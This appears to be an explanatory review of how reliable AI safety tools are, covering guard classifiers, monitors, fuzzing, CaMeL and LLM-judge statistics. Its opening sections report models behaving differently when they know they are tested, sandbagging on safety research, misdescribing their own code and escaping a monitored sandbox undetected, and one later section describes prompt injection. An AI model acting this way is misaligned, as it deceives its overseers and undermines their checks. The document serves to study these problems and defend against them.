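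Two small experiments suggest that models look better when they know they are being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment that offered an easy way to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt added that the environment was a benchmark. The same statement hardly affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose cheating rate fell from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work tentative, and it covers only one environment. Telling a model that it is being tested is also different from letting it work that out for itself.

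Gupta and colleagues took 150 of Bloom's conversations with Sonnet 4.5 and removed those in which the judge saw strong signs of test awareness, an unrealistic setting or an invalid test. The measured rate of self-favouring rose slightly. The filter removed all three faults together, so awareness may explain only part of the rise. Anthropic had already warned that Sonnet 4.5's habit of speculating about tests complicated the model's good result in the Petri pilot. In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic says its safety case is limited by the possibility that evaluation awareness is more common than it believes.

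When a model recognises that it is being tested, this casts more doubt on its good behaviour than on its bad behaviour. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examines Mythos 5's attempted attack in July on an open-source project, which targeted real people. When the researchers recreated the situation, the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results with other companies' models. They recommend that evaluators count bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation.

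### When a model writes the tool's code

Developers also use models to write the software that runs tests, filters and monitors. A model that writes this software badly can weaken a safety tool before anyone uses it. The damage may be hard to notice because a filter with a flawed rule still runs and blocks most of what it should.

Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks during training sometimes weakened safety-research code when working as a coding assistant. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues looked for similar behaviour in four leading models acting as coding assistants inside an AI company. They confirmed no cases of sabotage, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 often refused to take part in the safety work. Refusals slow the research down, but unlike hidden sabotage,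 they are visible to the researcher.

One of Bloom's ten planted quirks was "research sandbagging", meaning deliberately poor work on AI safety research. According to the meta-judge, even the ordinary Claude model did this in 14% of scenarios, by subtly lowering the quality of its work rather than refusing. Gupta and colleagues warn that Bloom is poorly suited to checking whether code works, because the judge may not be able to tell. Some of the 14% could therefore be ordinary mistakes misclassified as deliberate, and the judge could also have missed better-hidden flaws.

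A model's description of its own code isn't a reliable way to check that code. In peralice's wider benchmark, an automated grader marked some of Fable 5.2's solutions as cheating. After skimming the model's explanations, peralice at first suspected that the grader was faulty. A closer look showed that Fable 5.2 had claimed to use slightly different numbers from those in its code, and the difference mattered. Someone reviewing a new filter could make the same mistake by reading the model's summary instead of the code.

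Anthropic's August *Risk Report* treats diffuse sandbagging (deliberate underperformance spread over many tasks) as a separate threat and argues that safeguards would probably prevent it from causing a catastrophe. A developer can't rely on catching it in a single piece of work, since each flaw may look like an ordinary mistake.

Another option is to have a second model monitor the coding agent. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes this as typical practice, with the monitor reviewing the agent's actions and written reasoning. In the institute's tests, agents tried to get out of a simulated sandbox (a closed environment that limits what they can reach) while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. According to 凤凰网科技, Mythos 5.2 got out without raising an alarm in 45% of the attempts it made in the sandbox with the weakest protections,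 compared with less than 15% for earlier models.

That rate leaves out the 64% of runs in which Mythos 5.2 refused to try, so undetected escapes made up roughly 16% of all runs. The institute had also switched off the model's safeguards for the test. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions. The institute still considers monitoring useful, especially where misbehaviour is hard to hide or takes a lot of reasoning. But a small change that weakens a safety check may not need complicated actions or much reasoning.

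## Which designs inherit less?

A monitor that is itself a language model adds the faults of a second base model. Choosing that model from another family barely reduces the number of mistakes that go unnoticed, and probes that read a model's activations made checkers more accurate but no more independent. Developers can also change how much a tool depends on its base model. Some filters use a much smaller model or get their verdict from the model in a different way. Some bug finders run the code to check the bugs a model reports, and some agents have limits that hold even when an attack on the model succeeds.

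### From a prompted model to a small classifier

A filter made by prompting a general model keeps everything in that model, including its developer's idea of what is unsafe, which Alloula and colleagues found hard to override with a prompt. Running a large model on every message is also expensive. But the operator can change the policy by editing a paragraph and can switch to a better model as soon as one is released. Keeping everything doesn't always make a filter perform worse, since a prompted Qwen model beat the specialised models on average in Biskupski and Kleber's tests.

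Fine-tuning removes some of the base model's faults, but the developer can't be sure which. Some fine-tuned guards still answer messages instead of labelling them. Fine-tuning also requires a large set of labelled examples, and later training can undo it.

A filter that can't write text will never answer a message by mistake. Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues (2026), in *GLiGuard*, describe such a filter, which Fastino Labs released in May. It has 0.3 billion parameters, compared with 7 to 27 billion for the guards they tested it against. GLiGuard is an encoder, a type of model that turns a whole text into numbers at once and generates no words. Its input is a list of possible labels followed by the message, and a small additional network scores each label.

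| Guard | Base model | Prompts, average F1 | Replies, average F1 | Replies, SafeRLHF | Replies, XSTest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GLiGuard 0.3B | DeBERTa v3 | 87.7 | 82.7 | 84.5 | 74.3 |
| WildGuard 7B | Mistral v0.3 | 88.0 | 82.4 | 64.2 | 94.7 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | Qwen3 | 88.7 | 84.1 | 70.5 | 92.1 |
| PolyGuard 7B | Qwen2.5 | 89.4 | 69.3 | 63.3 | 63.4 |

The comparison between GLiGuard and WildGuard is the most informative, because both guards learned from the WildGuard training set. Their base models differ in type, and one is more than twenty times the size of the other, yet the guards' average scores are almost the same. The training data apparently mattered more than the base model for overall accuracy. But the guards make different mistakes. GLiGuard scores 20 points higher on SafeRLHF and 20 points lower on XSTest, which includes harmless requests that resemble harmful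 ones.

GLiGuard's weakness on XSTest fits the company's error analysis, which found that the model often reacts to single words. It flagged the fragment "Her email inbox" as a privacy violation and a question about family gatherings as hateful. It also missed some harmful requests that were phrased indirectly. Other apparent mistakes were faults in the benchmarks, one of which labelled a request for a hit man as safe.

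GLiGuard is also much faster, taking 26 milliseconds to label a short text compared with 426 for Qwen3Guard 8B. But much of this difference comes from how many words a guard generates. ShieldGemma 27B, which is more than three times the size of Qwen3Guard 8B, took 85 milliseconds because it outputs a single word. A developer could therefore make an ordinary guard much faster just by shortening its output.

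Small classifiers still inherit faults from the models they are built on. GLiGuard starts from DeBERTa, which Microsoft pretrained on general text, so it inherits DeBERTa's faults instead of a chat model's. It was also trained on labels from GPT-4.1, which sorted the unsafe training examples into kinds of harm. GPT-4.1 labeled only examples that the training set already marked as unsafe, so it was unlikely to pass on a blind spot about what is unsafe. The main benefit of using such a different base model would be that GLiGuard makes different mistakes from the chatbots it would screen, but Zaratiana and colleagues didn't test whether it does.

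### Asking which label explains the text

An ordinary guard takes a message and predicts its label. LLaDA-Guard, published in September by Lek, Mălan and colleagues (*Safety Reconstructed*, 2026), instead gives the model a label and measures how well it predicts the message. If the message is more predictable under "unsafe" than under "safe", the guard classifies it as unsafe.

The base model, LLaDA 8B, learned to fill in hidden words anywhere in a text, whereas most language models learn to write from left to right. For each label, the guard hides about 15% of the message and records how probable the model finds the hidden words. It does this three times with different words hidden, and uses the results to estimate:

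s = log P(text given "unsafe") − log P(text given "safe")

P(unsafe) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ)

The second formula assumes that safe and unsafe messages are equally common. If the text is equally probable under both labels, s is 0 and the guard outputs a 50% chance that the message is unsafe. If the text is 7.4 times as probable under "unsafe" as under "safe", s is 2 and the guard outputs 88%.

Lek and colleagues compared LLaDA-Guard with 12 other guards. The table shows four of these 13 guards. Its last column covers harmless prompts that contain alarming words.

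| Guard | Average calibration error | Average F1 | Harmless prompts passed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaDA-Guard 8B | 8.75% | 84.91 | 87.9% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 9.51% | 78.05 | 94.8% |
| WildGuard 7B | 10.91% | 84.83 | 77.0% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 13.84% | 82.75 | 80.2% |

LLaDA-Guard had the lowest calibration error of the 13 guards, so its confidence matched its accuracy most closely. Its lead over Llama Guard 3 was small, and Llama Guard 3 was better calibrated on two of the seven datasets but much less accurate overall. No other guard combined such good calibration with such high accuracy.

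It is less clear how much of the improvement comes from the new method. When Lek and colleagues had the same trained model predict the label in the ordinary way, its average F1 on five datasets fell from 83.3 to 79.2. That comparison favours the new method, because they had trained the model for it. They also didn't report calibration for the ordinary version, so the base model or the training data could explain some of the improvement.

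The researchers also tested whether a harmful prompt makes a guard label a safe reply unsafe. They attached the same 250 safe replies first to safe prompts and then to unsafe ones. With the unsafe prompts, the share of replies labelled unsafe rose by 6 percentage points for LLaDA-Guard, 31 for WildGuard and 42 for Qwen3Guard. It hardly changed for ShieldGemma and Nvidia's NemoGuard because they use a separate template for judging replies, which is a much simpler way to solve this particular problem.

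LLaDA-Guard contains at least as much of its base model as other guards do. Lek and colleagues trained it with LoRA, which leaves all the original weights in place, so the design changes only how the guard gets a verdict from those weights. They acknowledge that it also inherits the gaps, wrong labels and policy assumptions in its training data. It needs six passes through the model for each message, while an ordinary guard typically needs one. The tests covered only English.

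### A model proposes and a program confirms

No simple test can show whether a filter has judged a message's meaning correctly. Many software flaws are easier to verify because they make a program fail visibly. A developer can therefore have a model propose a flaw and write an input that should trigger it. A conventional program then runs the code on that input and checks for a crash or other forbidden behaviour. If nothing happens, the system drops the proposal. A nonexistent flaw proposed by the model wastes some computing time, but no maintainer has to read a false report.

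The US defence research agency DARPA tested this approach in its AI Cyber Challenge. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) studied the final, in which systems from seven teams worked without human help for about 143 hours in August 2025. The organisers planted 63 flaws in real open-source projects. Each team could spend up to $85,000 on computing and $50,000 on language models.

All the teams combined language models with fuzzing, which runs code on huge numbers of automatically varied inputs until something breaks. The models wrote starting inputs for the fuzzer, and in most systems they also looked for suspicious code. The first two rows below come from DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025).

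| | Found | Patched |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Planted flaws (63 in total) | 54 (86%) | 43 (68%) |
| Real flaws, DARPA's count | 18 | 11 |
| Real flaws, Zhang and colleagues' later count | 25 | 12 |

DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* puts total spending at $359,000. Language models accounted for $82,000, and other computing, such as fuzzing and running the code, cost more than three times as much. DARPA also gives an average cost of $152 per successful task, such as a proof or a patch, but several teams could succeed on the same flaw. Dividing the total by DARPA's count of 72 different flaws gives about $5,000 per flaw. A single team might pay less, since the seven teams duplicated much of each other's work.

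After the competition, Zhang and colleagues ran an ordinary fuzzer, without a language model, on the 63 planted flaws. It found 34, including 30 of the 40 in C programs but only 4 of the 23 in Java programs. The teams' systems found 22 flaws that the fuzzer missed, and the researchers credit language models for most of that improvement.

A fuzzer doesn't share a language model's blind spots. In the C programs, fuzzing gave the teams a second way to find most of the flaws their models missed. In Java, the teams depended much more on the models. About 94% of all spending on models went to two developers, Anthropic and OpenAI. If both developers' models miss the same kind of Java flaw, all seven systems could miss it.

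### What running the code can't catch

The confirming program can test only flaws that are proposed to it. Nine of the planted flaws escaped every team. Some lay behind several steps of encryption or encoding, where the models' small errors added up. Nobody knows how many real flaws the teams missed, because there is no complete list to compare with the 25 they found. Most of the planted flaws were modelled on known ones, so the 86% figure may overstate how well the teams would find new kinds of flaws.

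This limit matters most when the code's author is hostile. Suppose the museum uses such a system to check a stranger's mapping library, and text in the library causes the model to classify the code as harmless. The model then proposes nothing, so there is nothing to confirm. A fuzzer would still test the library, because it doesn't interpret comments or documentation.

Running the code can confirm a flaw but cannot rule one out. The organisers also sent the teams 13 warnings from conventional code scanners, five of them false. Systems that relied on triggering the flaw had no way to reject the false warnings, and the winning system accepted two of them after wrongly matching them to proofs it already had. Two systems that relied mainly on a language model's judgment could reject false warnings, but they made more mistakes, getting 10 and 9 of the 13 right.

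The confirming program can also be wrong. One planted flaw caused a crash only on the second run, so systems that ran each input only once discarded valid proofs. Another could be found only with a particular error detector, and just one team handled it correctly. Some flaws cause no crash. A clinic's booking system might show one patient's records to another without crashing, and the flaw would go undetected in testing unless someone had written a check for it. Fuzzing also needs a harness, a small program that feeds inputs to the code. Five projects had no harness, so the organisers left them out of the scoring.

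Patches are harder to confirm than flaws. Zhang and colleagues gave two coding agents a working proof of each planted flaw and asked for repairs. Experts then read the patches that passed every automatic check, meaning that the project still compiled, the proof no longer worked and the functional tests passed. They found that 26 of 57 patches from one agent were wrong, as were 20 of 53 from the other, Claude Code. In an image library, for example, one patch stopped the crash but produced the wrong colours at the edges of pictures. Other patches blocked the crash without repairing its cause.

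The two highest-scoring teams did better, with 16% and 21% of their patches wrong. A third team, Shellphish, submitted no wrong patches. It ran a fuzzer on each patched program for five minutes before submitting, though Zhang and colleagues suspect that strict filtering and the particular flaws the team patched also helped. Newer models probably write better patches than these teams' models, which were available in 2025, but their patches can still pass the tests and be wrong.

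### Limiting what an agent can reach

An agent that runs a stranger's code needs protection from that code as well as from its own mistakes. The risk is greatest in penetration testing, where an organisation authorises someone to attack its systems to find weaknesses before a criminal does. *Toward Secure AI-Powered Penetration Testing Agents* (T Y and Nath, 2026) surveys agents built for this work and divides their vulnerabilities into two groups.

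The first group of weaknesses comes from the base model and includes the effects of corrupted training data and the tendency to follow malicious text. The second group is introduced only when a developer adds memory, tools or communication between agents, so switching to a better base model wouldn't remove it. For example, an agent that stores a false note in its memory may act on it weeks later, whichever model it runs on.

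T Y and Nath argue that safeguards designed for chatbots don't suit penetration-testing agents. Such safeguards assume that a person is supervising, that the input is trustworthy and that the output is only text, but these agents work largely alone, take input from the system they are attacking and turn their output into commands. Dividing the work among several agents gives each a narrower job, but hostile text can spread through the messages between them. The survey classifies these risks but doesn't measure how often they cause harm.

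*Agentic AI and Security* (2025), a guide for software teams, recommends limiting what an agent can reach. It builds on Willison's warning about agents that have access to sensitive data, read untrusted content and can communicate with the outside world. An attacker needs all three to steal data through the agent, so removing any one of them greatly reduces the risk.

The agent has to read the library's code to review it, but the museum can keep it away from private data and the open internet. The agent could work in a sandbox that contains the library but no passwords or private files, with network access only to the service that runs the model. It then couldn't look up the library's history online, so the guide suggests splitting the task. A separate session searches the web without access to anything private, and a person reads its notes before the reviewing agent gets them.

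A sandbox protects only what is outside it. If it contains a password file and allows web access, an attacker could still trick the agent into sending the password out. The guide also advises giving agents only the permissions they need, such as reading a code repository but not changing it. These measures don't depend on the model resisting an attack, so they still help when its training fails. Fixed rules that block dangerous commands don't depend on the model either, but they can also fail. The security company Adversa AI found that such filters could be bypassed in 10 of 11 open-source agents, according to SC Media's *Shell injection flaw found in 10 of 11 open-source AI agents* (2026).

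### Keeping untrusted text away from decisions

Some agents need private data and outside communication. CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, lets an agent have both but stops untrusted text from choosing its actions. It uses two models and a conventional program.

Suppose a museum employee asks an agent to summarise the week's visitor complaints and email the summary to the director. The first model receives only this request and writes a short program that fetches the complaints, has them summarised and sends the result to the director. The second model, which has no tools, reads the complaints and writes the summary. The conventional program carries out the steps, tracks where each piece of data came from, and can block a step that breaks a security policy. An instruction hidden in a complaint might distort the summary, but it can't add a step to a plan that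 the first model has already written.

In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested CaMeL in October on teams of agents in which one agent delegates work to others. They ran each of five models on 949 tasks containing injections, without additional security policies.

| Model | Attack success rate without CaMeL | With CaMeL |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% |
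| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% |

The few attacks that still worked crossed from one agent to another because each agent treated the message it received as a trusted request. An extended version of CaMeL that keeps instructions separate from data when agents communicate stopped all of these attacks.

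The protection greatly reduces the number of tasks completed. On a separate benchmark of 112 professional tasks without attacks, CaMeL lowered the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. The extended version lowered it by another 3.2 points on average. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) had earlier summarized the original research as showing "comparable" task performance with CaMeL. The loss may be smaller for a single agent, which CaMeL was originally designed for, because the newer tests used teams, where a plan can fail in more places.

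Most of the failures happened because the first model has to write the whole plan before it sees any data. An ordinary agent that finds something unexpected can add a step, but a CaMeL agent can follow only the paths in its plan. In some tasks, one agent couldn't find data for the requested dates and returned data for nearby dates instead. The error went undetected, and the rest of the plan used the wrong data. Security reviews may be especially hard to plan in advance, because each step usually depends on what the last one revealed.

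In these results, CaMeL added little security to the strongest models and left many more tasks unfinished. Without it, GPT-5.5 resisted every attack and Fable 5 resisted all but 1.5%. But the benchmark's attacks didn't adapt to the model, and Peters-Gill and colleagues note that adaptive attacks have succeeded against every leading model tested. CaMeL's protection comes from its structure, so it should hold up better against an attacker who keeps trying. Whether that protection is worth the unfinished tasks depends on what the agent could damage.

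CaMeL also protects an agent's actions better than its conclusions. If the museum used it to review the mapping library, the second model would still have to read the code and report whether it was safe. Hidden text in the code couldn't make the agent email the museum's files to a stranger, but it could lead the model to report that a dangerous library was safe. A sandbox has the same limit. The museum would need evidence that doesn't depend on a model's reading of the code. Fuzzing can supply some of it, at least for flaws that make a program visibly fail.

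## How is the reliability of such a tool checked?

Running a program can confirm that a flaw is real, but evaluators can't check a chatbot's reply this way. For guard models, judges and auditors, they have to measure how often the verdicts are right, and the result depends heavily on which items are in the test.

### The same verdict and the right verdict

*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) borrows the terms "reliable" and "valid" from the social sciences. A measurement is reliable if repeating it gives the same result, and valid if the result reflects what the researchers set out to measure. A bathroom scale that always shows three kilograms too much is reliable but not valid.

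They argue that researchers adopted model judges before checking their validity, and that most existing studies test consistency rather than validity. One reason is probably that consistency tests are cheaper, since they don't need correct answers.

A judge can pass one reliability check and fail another. Qwen 3 8B, for example, was highly consistent in Norman and colleagues' tests despite its strong position bias. *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (2026) reports a 102-item study that met every requirement for handling cloned answers but failed both strict requirements for usefulness.

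Many papers use "reliability" for both accuracy and consistency. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), for example, counts accuracy as one component of reliability, alongside resistance to bias, independence of errors and a procedure that others can audit. A reader who sees that a judge is "95% reliable" should check whether the figure measures agreement with people or only consistency among the judge's own verdicts.

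### Human labels from the tool's own conditions

In the basic test of validity, the pharmacists label a sample of replies themselves and compare their labels with the tool's. To avoid distribution shift, the sample has to come from the conditions in which the tool will be used. For the pharmacy chain, that means its own chatbot's replies, in the languages its customers use.

Human labels are an imperfect standard. Chehbouni and colleagues examined how researchers use SummEval, a set of news summaries that people rated for qualities such as fluency. The original raters compared five summaries at a time on a scale from 1 to 5. Later studies tested model judges against those ratings, but one used a scale from 1 to 3 and another used 1 to 100. One study gave the judge no definition of fluency, one used its own, and a third repeated the original but contrasted fluency with "disfluency", a term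 for a speech disorder. If the judge and the raters followed different instructions, their agreement is hard to interpret.

Safety labels raise the same problem, as the refund request in Young's test of guards showed. An evaluator can reduce the problem by writing the policy first, giving it to both the human raters and the judge, and publishing how often the raters agreed with each other.

### Correcting an observed rate

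Once a labelled sample has given the judge's sensitivity and specificity, the evaluator can correct the rate that the judge reports. The formula reverses the earlier one for the expected measured rate:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Lee and colleagues take it from Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978 for imperfect tests such as medical screening.

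Suppose a judge flags 20% of a chatbot's responses as harmful, and its sensitivity and specificity are both 90%. The corrected rate is:

(0.20 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.10 / 0.80 = 12.5%

If specificity is 85% instead, the corrected rate is:

(0.20 + 0.85 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.85 − 1) = 0.05 / 0.75 ≈ 6.7%

A five-point change in specificity nearly halves the estimated rate, because most of the responses are harmless and even a small false alarm rate produces many flags. At a specificity of 80%, false alarms alone would account for the entire 20% of responses flagged. Below that, the formula gives a negative rate, which suggests that the specificity was measured on unsuitable data.

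The formula is also of little use when a judge is close to guessing. The lower of the two average accuracies in the coin-flip study was 53%. On a balanced set, that means sensitivity and specificity add up to 1.06, so the formula divides by 0.06, which multiplies any error in the observed rate by about 17.

An evaluator who only needs a pass or a fail can adjust the threshold instead, as *Noisy but Valid* (2026) does. If the chain accepts at most 5% harmful responses and the judge has 90% sensitivity and specificity, the judge's flags should stay below:

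0.10 + (0.90 − 0.10) × 0.05 = 14%

### Why the data must match

Lee and colleagues show that the correction still works when harmful responses are more common or less common in the labelled sample than in the test. The precision correction from the coin-flip study lacks this advantage, because precision depends on how common harmful responses are.

The correction does require the judge to have the same sensitivity and specificity in both sets. Lee and colleagues consider this realistic, because evaluators normally use the same judge and prompt throughout. That argument is weaker for safety tests, since a judge's error rates also depend on what it reads, as the coin-flip study showed. If the chain measured 90% specificity on everyday replies, but the judge's specificity on responses to attacks was only 85%, the chain would report 12.5% when the true rate was 6.7%. (Lee and colleagues discuss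 an extension in which the error rates may vary with features such as length or style.)

Comparing two chatbots makes the problem worse. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that one set of error rates may not suit both chatbots equally well. Suppose the judge flags 20% of each chatbot's responses, but often mistakes the second one's refusals for harmful content. An evaluator who assumed 90% specificity for both would report that they were equally harmful, although the second might be about half as harmful as the first.

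An evaluator also cannot avoid the need for trusted labels by estimating a judge's biases from the judge's verdicts. If a judge prefers longer answers and one model writes longer answers, the verdicts look the same whether that model's answers are better or only longer. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) shows that comparisons alone cannot separate these two explanations, but that a few trusted labels can test an assumption about the bias.

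### How certain is the corrected rate?

The evaluator has only estimates of the judge's sensitivity and specificity, and their uncertainty carries over to the corrected rate. Lee and colleagues give its approximate variance:

variance = [o(1 − o)/n + (1 − t)² × q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + t² × q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)²

Here o is the observed rate, t the corrected rate, q₀ the specificity and q₁ the sensitivity. The judge has scored n responses, and people have separately labelled m₀ responses as harmless and m₁ as harmful.

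Suppose the judge scores 1,000 responses and people label 200 others, 175 as harmless and 25 as harmful. If the judge flags 20% of the 1,000 as harmful and its false positive and false negative rates are both 10%, the corrected rate is 12.5%, with a 95% margin of error of about 6 percentage points either way. Having the judge score a million more responses would only reduce the margin to about 5 points, because most of the uncertainty comes from the human labels.

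The evaluator could also ignore the judge and count the harmful responses among the 200 that people labelled. If those are a random sample of the chatbot's responses, the margin is about 4.6 points, which is smaller than the corrected judge's. The correction uses the labels only to measure the judge's mistakes, not to estimate how common harmful responses are.

Lee and colleagues work out when an estimate from the corrected judge is more precise than one from the same number of human labels. With unlimited judged responses and 90% sensitivity and specificity, it is more precise only if the true rate is between about 17% and 83%. They then tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where users choose the better of two answers. None met the condition for greater precision, although Claude Opus 4.6 came closer than weaker judges. GPT-4.1 mini did meet it on another benchmark, AlpacaEval. In a separate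 test on Chatbot Arena, their 95% intervals contained the true win rate at least 95% of the time but were 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

### At most half of the labels

A better method combines both sources. It takes the judge's rate on the large set and adds the average difference between the human labels and the judge's verdicts on the small set. It also gives the judge less weight if its verdicts correlate weakly with the labels. The table compares the three approaches in the example with 200 labels.

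| Method | 95% margin |
| --- | --- |
| Human labels alone | ±4.6 points |
| Judge's rate on 1,000 responses, corrected with the formula | ±6.1 points |
| Judge and labels combined | ±3.7 points |

The combined method needs labels from a random sample of the responses being tested. If harm is more common in the labelled set than in those responses, the combined estimate is biased but the corrected one isn't, so the choice between the methods depends on where the labels come from.

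Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, worked out how much a judge can help at best. They considered every method that gives the right answer on average and treats the judge's verdicts as simple yes-or-no scores. The largest share of human labels that any of these methods can save is:

ρ²

where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true labels. In the example, ρ² is 0.44, so 112 labels with unlimited judge verdicts would be as informative as 200 labels alone.

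They then proved that ρ² is at most 0.5 when the judge is right at least half the time but no more often than the tested model. An evaluator who needs 1,000 labels to assess a new model without the judge would therefore still need at least 500 with it, however many verdicts it supplied. New models are often better than the available judges, so this limit applies where evaluators most want to save work.

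In a safety test, the judge's accuracy is compared with the share of the model's responses that are safe. A well-behaved chatbot might respond safely 99% of the time, and few judges are right that often. With a true harm rate of 1% and a judge with 95% sensitivity and specificity, ρ², the squared correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true labels, is only 0.14. Such a judge saves less labelling as the chatbot gets safer.

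Dorner and colleagues checked the limit on two benchmarks, using judges such as GPT-4. With yes-or-no verdicts, the possible saving exceeded half only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Letting the judge give probabilities helped a little. The limit doesn't apply when judging is much easier than the task itself, or when developers have enough data to train a specialised judge. It also applies to poorly instructed human raters if they are less accurate than the model.

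The same work shows why high agreement with people is weak evidence that a judge ranks models correctly. Suppose several models answer yes-or-no questions, and each gets right everything the judge gets right, plus some questions the judge gets wrong. The judge marks every additional correct answer as a mistake, so it ranks the best model last. More generally, if an evaluator knows only that a judge agrees with people 85% of the time, two models are certain to be ranked in the right order only if they differ by more than 30 points.

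### Private test items

A test with accurate labels can still give misleading results if the developer trained the tool on the test items. This may be why Qwen3Guard did much worse on new prompts, though Young's data couldn't show whether it was. An evaluator can prevent the problem by keeping the items secret, as Trajectory Labs did with its injection scenarios.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has started a programme on this principle. *NIST Launches AI Evaluation Program With Secure Testbed for Model Assessment* (Bordoloi, 2026) describes a closed environment in which NIST tests models on data their developers haven't seen. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, NIST intends the results to be more objective than those from public benchmarks. The programme begins with models that analyse images, so it doesn't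 yet cover guards or safety judges.

When a test is kept private, outsiders can't check its labels. HaloGuard's and GLiGuard's developers found wrong labels in public benchmarks by reading the items their tools had apparently failed. Someone independent needs to check a private test's labels in the same way.

### Stress tests with altered inputs

When Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant added apologies, they were running a stress test, in which evaluators alter an item and check whether the verdict changes when it should. Dev, Sloan and colleagues at RAND, a policy research organisation, released software in March that automates such tests (*Judge Reliability Harness*, 2026).

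The harness takes items from a benchmark and uses a language model to rewrite them. Some rewrites, such as adding blank lines, paraphrasing the text or lengthening it without changing its content, should leave the verdict unchanged. Another rewrite reverses the correct verdict, for example by turning a refusal into a harmful answer. A second model checks the rewrites, and a person can accept, edit or reject them.

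Dev and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick as judges. The table shows the four judges' average scores on two safety benchmarks. A score is the share of altered items on which the judge gave the expected verdict.

| Change to the item | FORTRESS | HarmBench |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None, same item repeated | 83% | 68% |
| Layout only (three versions) | 73% to 83% | 50% to 62% |
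| Paraphrase | 58% | 72% |
| Longer version | 65% | 77% |
| Correct verdict reversed | 50% | 63% |

The last row is the most worrying. On FORTRESS, which tests misuse that threatens national security and public safety, the judges gave the new correct verdict only half the time. They were fairly consistent when an item was repeated, so repetition alone would not have revealed the problem.

Dev and colleagues conclude that changes in layout do more harm than changes in wording. That holds for HarmBench but not for FORTRESS, where paraphrases did more harm. On HarmBench, the judges scored only 68% even without any changes, so layout can't explain the whole shortfall.

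These results are preliminary, since Dev and colleagues describe using only ten items from each of these benchmarks. A score of 50% on ten items is consistent with a true rate from about 19% to 81%. This is weak evidence for ranking the judges, so the finding that the cheap Llama model was usually the most reliable is tentative. No judge did well on everything, and average scores fell to between 37% and 53% on student essays graded from 1 to 6.

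A fourth benchmark, AgentHarm, contained 16 records of agents at work. The harness made one version of each record that broke the rules and one that followed them. Claude Opus 4.5, which replaced Sonnet 4.5 for this benchmark, missed five of the 16 violations, while the other three judges missed two each. Gemini also wrongly flagged four of the 16 acceptable records. A combination of three judges did no better than the best single judge.

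Human reviewers had to edit 14 of the 16 records that were meant to break the rules, compared with two of the acceptable ones. The researchers attribute this mainly to the safety restrictions of GPT-4o, which rewrote the records. The tool for testing judges had thus inherited a flaw that would have weakened the test without the human review.

### Repeated runs and swapped judges

Evaluators often swap judges to see whether a result depends on the judge. The comparison is hard to interpret unless they also run the first judge twice, because some verdicts would change even with the same judge. Epstein (2026), in *Thumb on the scale*, measured both effects in October using a wargame, an exercise in which players act out a crisis and a referee decides what happens.

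Epstein used 378 scripted actions from nine games about a security incident involving AI agents. Each player stated the odds that an action would succeed, the referee turned them into a target number, and a 20-sided die roll decided the outcome. Epstein kept every roll fixed and changed only the referee. In one case, the player claimed a 60% chance and the die showed 10. Under the rulebook, the target was 9 and the roll gained 2, so the action succeeded. As referee, Gemini 3.1 Pro set a target of 12 and added nothing to the roll, so the same action failed.

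In one method, the judges started from the rulebook's number and could adjust it, as with a scoring guide. In the other, they set the number themselves, as with an overall grade. The table shows the share of outcomes that changed.

| Comparison | Judge adjusts the rulebook's number | Judge decides freely |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Opus 5 run again | 2.9% | 15.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro run again | 6.1% | 13.5% |
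| Opus 5 replaced by Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.7% | 17.5% |
| Change expected from repetition alone | 4.4% | 14.7% |

When the judges decided freely, replacing Opus with Gemini changed 17.5% of outcomes, but two equally noisy judges with no real difference between them would have disagreed on 14.7%. The excess was about three percentage points under either method, and nine games are too few to confirm it. Someone who swapped the judges without running each more than once would have attributed mostly random variation to the choice of model.

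Epstein acknowledges that it is unsurprising for a fixed starting point to make judges more consistent. It doesn't make them more accurate. The rulebook's number came from the players' own claims about their chances. The study measures only reliability, because the wargame has no correct answers and Epstein collected no human rulings. It is also untested whether judges that grade AI models would behave the same way.

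Similar overall success rates can hide many changed verdicts. Of the 378 actions, 271 succeeded under the rulebook and 279 under a panel of four judges. The totals differ by only eight, but the panel changed 40 outcomes, turning 24 failures into successes and 16 successes into failures. This may not matter to an evaluator who wants only a success rate, but a developer who plans to retrain a chatbot on the failures would have a different set to train on.

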